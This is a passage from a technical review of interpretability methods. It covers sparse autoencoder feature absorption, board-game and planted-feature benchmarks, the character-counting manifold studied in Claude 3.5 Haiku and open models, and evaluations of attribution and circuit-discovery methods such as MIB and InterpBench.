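This measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed letter or where the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers. Even so, the measure detected absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a design for hierarchical features, still uses the first-letter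 test.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which an SAE has, for example, one feature for capital L and another for small l. A researcher can find both and combine them. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by adding features to a probe one at a time and checking whether the F1 rises by more than 0.03. With absorption, the exceptions seem arbitrary, and each excepted word may have its own feature.

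Boards contain the same kind of hierarchy, because "pawn on e4 and knight on f3" implies "pawn on e4". If the feature for the pair absorbs the single pawn, coverage falls, but reconstruction barely worsens because the pair still indicates the pawn with high precision. Karvonen and colleagues found this pattern but didn't measure absorption, so absorption is only a plausible explanation for it.

### Detecting illegal moves

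An SAE might be useful even if its features don't match squares. Cao and colleagues tested this by inserting illegal moves into Othello games and trying to detect them from Othello-GPT's activations. Each illegal move landed on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or was legal only for the other player.

Their detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z travels from one move to the next:

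dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

They compare this step with the average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for the same move number in legal games, and reverse the sign so that unusually short steps score high:

gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

The detector's score for move t is proportional to the average of g over moves t to t+3 minus the average of g over moves t−4 to t−1.

This gave an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activations. The AUROC was higher for moves that trapped nothing (0.76) than for moves onto occupied squares (0.60). Cao and colleagues then computed the same step lengths from the feature strengths of eight types of SAE, chosen to have roughly similar numbers of active features. Several types improved on the raw activations, and the best, a Gated SAE, reached about 0.75.

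The improvement is modest, and part of it may come from picking the best of eight SAEs on the same 500 games. By comparison, a linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94. A detector at this level also raises many false alarms. At its best threshold, the detector using raw activations caught about 66 per cent of illegal moves but also flagged about 32 per cent of legal ones. The method also needs the next three moves, so it can't stop an illegal move before play continues.

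The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the SAE's features are correct, because the detector adds up changes across all 8,192 features regardless of what each one means. An SAE could make illegal moves easier to detect by enlarging some differences between activations and shrinking others, even if no single feature corresponded to anything in the game.

### Do the usual scores track the truth?

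Most SAEs are trained on language models, where there is no board to check. Researchers instead count how many features are active on average, a number called L0, and measure how well the model works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The second measure is

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

where each H is the model's prediction loss, with the reconstruction in place, with the activation set to zero, or with the activation untouched. A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm.

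Karvonen and colleagues compared the usual measures of SAE quality, L0 and loss recovered, with two based on the board, coverage and board reconstruction. SAEs that reconstruct activations well from few features scored better on both kinds of measure. But SAEs with 8,192 features did better than those with 4,096 on coverage and board reconstruction, an improvement that did not show up in L0 and loss recovered.

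Planted features allow a stricter comparison because the correct directions are known too. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place their 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. They train SAEs with only 4,096 features because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model does. They measure how similar each SAE's directions are to the planted ones, and how well each feature's firing matches that of its closest planted direction.

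Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed activations poorly. They have to reconstruct the activation from the first few features alone as well as from the full set. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one by one and subtract what each explains before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the same directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more. The Matching Pursuit SAEs' reconstruction improved while their recovery of the planted features got worse, apparently because their flexible way of choosing features let them use accidental overlaps between directions. Reconstruction error alone would have suggested that the SAEs were learning more about the data.

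Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent planted features. The SAEs scored lower, which is unsurprising because only the probes had labels. But the probes' score shows that a weighted sum could recover the information, so nonlinear representations don't explain why the SAEs fell short.

### A benchmark that marks down a perfect SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same planted data to audit SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. It also reruns tests on the same SAE with different random seeds and checks whether scores improve as an SAE trains. Two of the six tests failed badly.

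Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the SAE features most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features that matter most for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes. Both tests seem reasonable, because if an SAE separates concepts cleanly, removing one should not affect the others.

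The audit built a perfect SAE from the planted directions and gave it the correct strengths. At the usual setting, which removes ten features, this SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal. The rank correlation between the test's scores and the SAEs' similarity to the planted directions was 0.65 with ten features removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, so at 500 better SAEs tended to score lower. For Targeted Probe Perturbation, the correlation at the usual setting was −0.03. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests also fell as SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B.

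Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features, did much better. On tasks involving the 4,096 most frequent features, its results had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the similarity between the SAEs' directions and the planted ones. But it saturates with 16 features. Probes on almost every trained SAE then classified single planted features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although the average similarity of directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test in the audit, but it still had trouble separating variants of one design.

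These results describe how the tests behave on SynthSAEBench and a few language models. The correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal changed from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the planted data, so its exact value isn't very informative. But a good test should not be that sensitive, and it should not rank a perfect SAE below a third of the trained ones on any plausible data.

### Known neurons in a model that reads text

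In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to keep a known answer while training a real language model, rather than using planted activations, which don't come from a trained network. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, with known strengths.

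This is the kind of sum that an SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the outputs of the third MLP, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They also trained a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. For each neuron, they found the learned direction most similar to its vector, then averaged these similarities.

| | Error (share of variance) | Average similarity to the neurons |
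|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE reconstructed the outputs fairly accurately but recovered the neurons poorly. For comparison, 8,192 random directions spread evenly over the model's 256 dimensions would have an average best similarity of about 0.24, and an SAE that found every neuron would score 1.

The transcoder's better result is surprising because the SAE is given the vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP's input. Korznikov and colleagues think this harder task is the reason, since many sets of directions can reconstruct the outputs well, but fewer also make it possible to predict from the input which directions should be active. A transcoder also has nearly the same structure as the MLP it imitates, which could give it an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore varied the number of active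 features and the rule for selecting them, and the transcoder still did better in every case.

The neurons are also easier to describe than those in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss. After a language model described what a neuron responds to, the same model could use the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new text with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary transformer's neurons. But the known vectors describe only what the MLP adds. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which mixes contributions from attention and from several layers, so the known vectors don't provide a correct dictionary for it.

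### What a board has that planted features lack

Korznikov and colleagues criticise board games and planted data for not involving natural language. The criticism is fair to both, but board games differ from planted data in ways that matter for testing SAEs.

Someone who plants features must choose how many there are, how strongly they overlap, which ones fire together and how deep the hierarchies go. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for a language model, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include. Training determines all of this in a chess model. The model can store the board in any form that suits its computation, including forms that violate the SAE's assumption that activations are sums of directions.

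The chess model also uses its activations to predict moves, so researchers can replace the activations with an SAE's reconstruction and check whether the predictions stay the same. They can also edit one feature and check whether the legal moves the model predicts change to match those the program computes. SynthSAEBench has no later layers that use the activations, so researchers can test whether a feature is correct, but the feature doesn't affect any output. The Sparse Transformer has later layers, but its known neurons come from forcing the network into the sparse form that SAEs are designed to find.

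The state of a board doesn't show which directions in the network are correct. When no single SAE feature tracks a knight on f3, the SAE may have split up a unit that the network uses, or the network may never have represented that square separately. The probes' score of 98 per cent shows that the information is present, but not how the network divides it up. The evidence is weaker for harder chess concepts. Linear probes reached an F1 of only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, and the best SAE features reached 0.38 and 0.33. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to represent such properties linearly, and that further experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all.

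## What did a study of character counting show about features and attribution?

The board tests split the state into yes-or-no properties, such as whether a knight is on f3. A character count has ordered values, so 42 is close to 43 and far from 90, and a network can arrange its activations to reflect that order. Gurnee and colleagues traced this count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that had learned from ordinary documents where to break lines.

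### The labels for one line

The study's main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum".

| Quantity | Value at "called" | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | 42 | Characters since the last line break |
| Line width | 50 | The setting used to wrap the text |
| Characters remaining | 50 − 42 = 8 | Width minus count |
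| Length of the next word | 9, with its space | The word that actually follows |

The model should therefore break the line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". Adding "tin" brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should continue on the same line.

Only the character count is strictly a function of the text the model has received. The two lines before this one have 49 and 47 characters. The line width must therefore be at least 49, and it can't be more than 52, or the next word, "the", would have fit on the first of those lines. At a width of 52, "aluminum" and a full stop would fit on this line. These two lines alone don't determine the right answer, and an ideal predictor would assign probability to several widths. The label for the next word has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the model predicts the word correctly. Haiku gave a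 line break a probability of 0.79 here.

### From token lengths to a line break

Each token's initial vector already contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first layer use these vectors to estimate the character count. At the start of a line, such a head puts all its attention on the last line break, then gradually moves it to the most recent tokens, so the attention left on the line break indicates how many tokens the line has so far. The head in effect multiplies this number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Once one of these heads no longer attends to the line break, it estimates about 40 characters by default. It lowers the estimate if the recent tokens have fewer than four characters and raises it if they have five or more. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an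 R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

To see how the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95 per cent of the variation between them. The researchers call this curve a manifold. It is one-dimensional because a single number gives the position along it, but it bends through six dimensions.

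A curve can store 150 counts in a few dimensions while keeping their vectors about equally long and neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous to keep neighbours distinguishable, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Packing so many points into so few dimensions also causes ringing, in which the similarity of two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts move apart.

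The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line breaks on a similar curve. A circle is enough to show how this works. Put count i at angle θi and width k at angle θk, with both vectors of length one. If an attention head turns the count by a further angle θε, the match between the two vectors is

cos(θk − θ(i + ε)) = cos(θ(k − i − ε))

Near the end of the line, the match between the line width k and the character count i is greatest when k − i = ε, meaning ε characters remain. The match depends only on this difference, so the same head works for lines of any width. If count and width were each represented along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak.

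Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the count and width vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head transforms them, the highest similarities reach almost 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width best. A single head is not enough, because one of them gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the values.

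Late in the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot them as the two axes of a graph, the points where the word is too long to fit all lie on one side of a diagonal, so a weighted sum is enough to decide whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues found the dividing plane from averages, and it predicted line breaks on individual tokens with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

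Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and they expect the last step to be more complicated when the next word has several tokens.

### Ten features for one number

The researchers first saw this mechanism in a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that can span several layers. Ten of the features vary smoothly with the character count. Each is active over a range of counts. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count rises. Two features are active at "called", one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and one for roughly 45 to 65. These limits are approximate, since the true count of 42 is outside the second range. The relative strengths of neighbouring features indicate where the count lies between their peaks. This arrangement is called tiling because the features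 cover the curve like overlapping tiles.

The ten features together form a single scale, but none of them represents 42 characters or the count as a whole. Someone who looked at the features one at a time could describe each correctly and still not notice the scale.

The same problem affects attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how strongly each excites or inhibits others. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line feed into features for an approaching boundary. The most influential feature responds when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". These steps agree with the mechanism the researchers later worked out in detail.

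But a line with 90 characters would activate different count features, so its graph would have different nodes even though the same heads perform the same rotation. If ten features covered the count and ten the width, a complete description could need 100 interactions between pairs of features. Some features also split further: three respond to similar counts, starting at around 20 characters, but one does so at every line width, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of a line. Gurnee and colleagues call this unnecessary complication a "complexity tax". The graph is accurate about which features affect which, but it doesn't show that a single rotation explains many of the connections.

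The features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers' first attempt with probes and patching failed. They had been looking for the count along a single direction, and they hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. They found the boundary heads by using the graph, where one head's attention came mainly from a match between a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and a feature for current counts of 35 to 50.

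Dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known character counts. The unsupervised method found the right features, but the researchers needed a computed label to identify them. If no program could have labeled the concept, they might have gone no further than calling each one a "newline feature".

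### Do the probes, features and edits agree?

A linear probe after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This sounds nearly perfect, but if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, it would mean a typical error of

43.3 × √(1 − 0.985) ≈ 5.3 characters

where 43.3 is the standard deviation of the counts. A separate probe that chooses among 150 possible counts has a typical error of 5. An error of that size could easily reverse the decision about "aluminum", which misses fitting by a single character. The representation does become sharper over the next layers.

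When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten unsupervised count features alone, the average curve stayed close to the real one, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The directions of the probes and the features also show the same ringing as the averages. But these methods all use the same activations, so their agreement doesn't show that the model uses the curve.

The researchers therefore removed the directions that contain the curve from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere, which is good evidence that what they removed was specific to line breaking. They also edited the count at "called" by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers to avoid conflicting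 counts. With its space and full stop, "aluminum." takes ten characters, so the line break should disappear once the count is 40 or lower. Editing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line.

Another check came from the heads' behaviour on other text. Some of the counting heads also attend to `@@`, which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. This weakness would have been hard to guess from a probe's accuracy. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention from the heads tended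 to disrupt the prediction more.

### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

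| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 0.49 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 does far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410M, probably because they were trained on different kinds of text. The probe score also poorly predicts how well a model breaks lines. Every Gemma-3 model places far more line breaks correctly than Pythia-160M, but Gemma-3-4B has a lower R², possibly because a single weighted sum fits a strongly bent curve badly.

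In all the models except GPT-2, the average activations follow a smooth curve, and three directions capture 94 to 98 per cent of the variation. In Haiku, capturing 95 per cent took six directions. The layer where the count is most readable also comes later than in Haiku, and is never one of the first two. These differences may come partly from the set-up. Every line had the same width, so the characters remaining were always 150 minus the count, and a probe for one was also a probe for the other. The later peaks could therefore reflect the model's estimate of the remaining space. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

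Sinii and Balagansky also looked for count features in public SAEs. They ranked features by how much their average activation changed with position in the line, because a feature that rises and then falls can have almost no linear correlation with the count. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such feature peaks near character 62, and the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. They then read each feature's automated description, which a language model writes from passages where the feature is active. The descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the counting role. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read passages themselves. The passages may have little in common except their position in the line, which is hard to notice in a list of excerpts.

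Two further studies tested whether open models use these curves. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix representing the character count in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the helix's three main directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, so the geometry matters for the task.

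But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely fell, to 12.9. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 but hardly improved the helix, whose fit to the ideal shape rose from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the improvement must therefore involve something outside the three directions that the researchers identified, which shows that a tool can find a representation the model depends on and still miss much of what limits its performance.

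*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study. They asked the model for sentences of an exact length, such as ten words ending in "telescope", and found three attention heads in one layer that respond more strongly as the end of the sentence approaches. The same heads also help when the model has to infer the length from earlier examples. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the next string would be shorter too. Inside these heads, the curves for current position and target length line up as they do in Haiku, with the same ringing.

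Features tile some ordered quantities less well than others. For indentation and table rows, Bassi and Tomar found that the features mostly mark the first value, such as no indentation, rather than dividing up the whole range.

### Testing a dictionary on a continuous variable

Coverage, the score used for the board games, would make the count features look like failures. Suppose a feature is active at every count from 35 to 55, and each count is equally common. For the property "the count is 42", the feature has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/21, which gives an F1 of about 0.09. Changing the property to "the count is between 35 and 55" would raise the F1 to 1, but only because we chose the label to suit the feature. A fairer test would predict the count from the whole group of features and report the error in characters.

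It also matters how many features that takes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define a compact solution, which they call capture. If a curve lies in k dimensions, an SAE captures it when one fixed group S of at most k features satisfies

‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features i in S

for every point x on the curve, where ε is the permitted error. The same few features then describe every value. At the other extreme, each feature covers its own part of the curve. Between the two is what Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, where many redundant features overlap and no small group is enough.

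They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined curves for concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. Reconstruction kept improving even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions each curve occupies, so the SAEs were in the diluted state. Among the features for years, some followed the last digit, so they were active once every decade, while others indicated the decade. Haiku's representation of the character count is much tidier. It has ten features for six dimensions, and the features have similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. Less regular concepts may not be this tidy.

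As with board reconstruction, predicting the count requires knowing which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to find such groups without labels. Comparing the features' directions didn't work, because features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. They did better by checking which features are active together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. Two features that cover different parts of the same curve will rarely be active at once. The comparison covered only three features for each of three concepts. Character counts would allow a stricter test, since we could check whether a method groups the ten count features together and keeps the line-width features separate.

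Finally, an edit to the group should have the effect that the program predicts. To move the count from 42 to 30, we would have to weaken the features around 42 while strengthening those around 30. Strengthening only one feature could move the activation off the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason that steering a model with single features often works badly. A successful edit would make room for "aluminum" on the line without changing which word the model expects.

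## Do attribution and circuit methods find the parts that do the work?

Editing a group of features can show that the group carries a variable, but not which parts of the network computed it. Researchers look for those parts with attribution and circuit methods, which produce rankings. An input attribution ranks the tokens of a prompt by their contribution to one prediction. Other methods rank attention heads and MLPs, or the edges between them. An edge runs from each part of a transformer to every later part, because each part reads the sum of everything earlier parts have added to the residual stream. Researchers keep the top-ranked edges as a circuit. The circuit is faithful if the network still behaves normally when they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from another input.

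A computed label doesn't show which edges should rank highest. For 17 + 25, a program computes a carry of 1, but the network may compute the carry in layer 3 or layer 20, in one head or in ten, or not at all. Even networks trained on the same task can differ. For example, one of Sharma and colleagues' bracket models had its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second.

Researchers can get around this problem in two ways. They can swap activations between two runs and check the network's output against the output a program predicts. They can also build a network around a circuit they chose and test whether a method finds it.

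### How a method scores an edge

Let a be what one part normally sends along an edge, and a′ what it sends on a corrupted input. Exact patching puts a′ in place of a and measures the change in a score m, usually how strongly the network prefers the right answer to a wrong one. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients:

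change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · (gradient of m at a)

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with a. Suppose m is the smaller of a and 1, a is 3 and a′ is 0. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a′ and a. Here the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

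### Swapping the carry

Interchange-intervention accuracy tests a claim about where a network holds a variable. Suppose we think that certain directions at one layer hold the carry.

1. Choose a base sum and a source sum, such as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47.
2. Run the program on the base sum, but with the carry from the source sum. The ones digit is still 2, the carry is now 0, and the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the program's answer is 32.
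3. Run the network on the base sum, but replace its values along the supposed carry directions with those from the source sum.
4. Count a match if the network answers 32.

The accuracy is the share of pairs that match:

accuracy = matching pairs / all pairs

If the directions have no effect, the network will still answer 42. If they hold the whole answer, it will answer 77.

Not every pair can distinguish these cases. Suppose the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. The numbers being added have the same tens digits in both sums, and only the carry differs. When the source's carry replaces the base's, the program outputs 82, which is also the answer to the source sum. Directions that hold the finished answer, or only its tens digit, would therefore pass the test too.

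### What the benchmark found

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has one track that uses this accuracy to compare methods for locating variables and another that compares methods for finding circuits. Three of its tasks have variables that a program can compute: two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. The benchmark also includes school science questions and facts about cities, which need an external answer key.

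The multiple-choice task has two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the original question, labelled A, B, C, D, and third in a source question, labelled E, Z, F, L. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer C, the third label in the original question, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer F.

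These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Option's letter | Option's position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
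| Whole activation | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search learns new directions from the program's predictions, so its lead is unsurprising. Comparing the three methods that select from a fixed set is more informative, because they all use the same predictions to choose. SAE features did worse than the activation's ordinary dimensions in every column. Copying the whole activation is guaranteed to score 100 per cent, because the last activation before the output determines the letter.

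The results for the carry are weaker than they look. Half of the pairs were random and half differed only in the carry, like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 per cent on the random pairs, since half of them have the same carry, and zero on the carry pairs. Its overall score would be about 25 per cent. An intervention that copied only the tens digit of the answer would pass nearly all the carry pairs and few random ones, and so score a little over 50 per cent. Mueller and colleagues found what looked like a carry in Llama's middle layers using the carry pairs, but it failed completely on random pairs, and they think it was probably the tens digit. They judged the results on Gemma-2-2B, which receives each digit as a separate token, to be at chance. The models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly.

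### Faithful circuits

To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the network's preference m for the right answer it preserves:

f = (m(circuit) − m(no edges)) / (m(network) − m(no edges))

An f of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full network does. They measure f for circuits with 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, plot it against circuit size, and take the area between the curve and 1. The best possible area is 0. Random rankings score about 0.75, the area we get if circuits with up to half the edges recover nothing and only the complete network recovers everything.

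Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. The version that interpolates between inputs scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the sentences about Mary and John in all four language models. Rankings of individual dimensions, which include all of a dimension's outgoing edges at once, scored between 0.29 and 0.38 without integrated gradients.

A score near zero doesn't mean that tiny circuits work, though, because circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges and everything from 2 per cent onwards would still score about 0.015.

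The best circuits for Llama's arithmetic scored 0.00, so the methods had found edges that are enough to reproduce the answers. They did not reveal what passes along those edges, and nobody could find a carry in the same model. The results also don't show that these are the only edges that would work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that ablating a circuit measures the effect of that ablation, which doesn't establish a unique location for the behaviour.

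### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used both tracks. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that an edge's attribution can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so they resampled the training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They entered circuits for nine combinations of task and model. By the area score, where lower is better, four of these equalled or slightly beat the best earlier result, and another four were worse by 0.01 to 0.03. The ninth, for Llama on multiple-choice questions, was much worse, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Another team did well by averaging the scores of several attribution methods. The baseline scores in the competition's report match those from MIB's public test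 set, while the new entries ran on a private one, so small differences between them mean little.

On the variable track, one team added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. Average accuracy in Llama rose from 75 to 84 per cent for the continent of a city, but fell from 54 to 53 per cent for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any variable, including one that isn't in the model, much as a large probe can learn to compute a variable itself.

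The circuit track is also coarse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the track to test a replacement for the gradients in attribution patching, and notes that the track ranks whole attention heads and MLPs. A good score on the track is therefore limited evidence that a method can rank single neurons.

### Building the circuit first

One example program for the compiler *Tracr* computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Tracr converts the program into a graph of operations, then turns each operation on a single token into an MLP and each operation that combines tokens into an attention head. It gives each intermediate result its own dimensions of the residual stream. In the compiled network, an MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a head then averages these numbers over the tokens so far. For the string "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3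 and 1/2. The correct circuit consists of that MLP and that head, since the other layers do nothing.

But most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so it is a poor substitute for a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses ordinary small transformers trained to follow known circuits. It has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

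Their training method turns the interchange test into an objective. They assign each step of the program to a part of the transformer, then train on three losses:

- When they swap a step's value in the program and the assigned part's activation in the transformer, the two outputs should match.
- When they swap the activation of a part with no assigned step, the output should stay correct.
- With no swaps, the output should be correct.

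Without the second loss, the transformer could pass every interchange test while unassigned parts helped compute the output. Gupta and colleagues trained models without this loss and confirmed that parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

Even with all three losses, the circuit is known only for the kind of intervention used in training. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, many parts outside the circuits affected the output. In one model, half of these parts changed the output on at least 75 per cent of inputs. This may be due more to zeroing than to the circuits, since zeroing can push a network into states that it never normally reaches, but calling the circuits "known" is still a slight overstatement.

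### Which methods found it?

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the models, scoring each method by its AUROC for telling circuit edges from other edges. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and dropping those that hardly affect the output. It clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, scored against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found the two about equally good, so the choice of reference circuits affected the conclusion. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain attribution patching did poorly.

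The last result may be due to how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every interchange test was perfect. They argue that a method that can't find the circuits in these small models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art ones. But if the small gradients caused the failure, a method could fail here and still work on an ordinary language model.

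Mueller and colleagues also trained one model of this kind on the sentences about Mary and John. This lets researchers compare a method's faithfulness on real models with its success at finding a built-in circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, area (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, area (0 is best) | Built-in circuit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
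| Attribution patching, swapped activations | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but ranked the built-in circuit's edges worse than chance. Information flow routes compare what one part writes with what the next one reads, without intervening. They produced unfaithful circuits but found the built-in circuit as well as integrated gradients over inputs did. A method's faithfulness on a language model therefore doesn't predict how well it will recover a known circuit, at least in this model.

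The exact order may not be reliable. A random ranking should average 0.5 but scored 0.44, which suggests that luck alone can shift a score by several points, and most of the better methods are within ten points of each other. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They mention another problem that more examples wouldn't fix. Exact patching measures each edge separately, so it can miss edges that substitute for each other.

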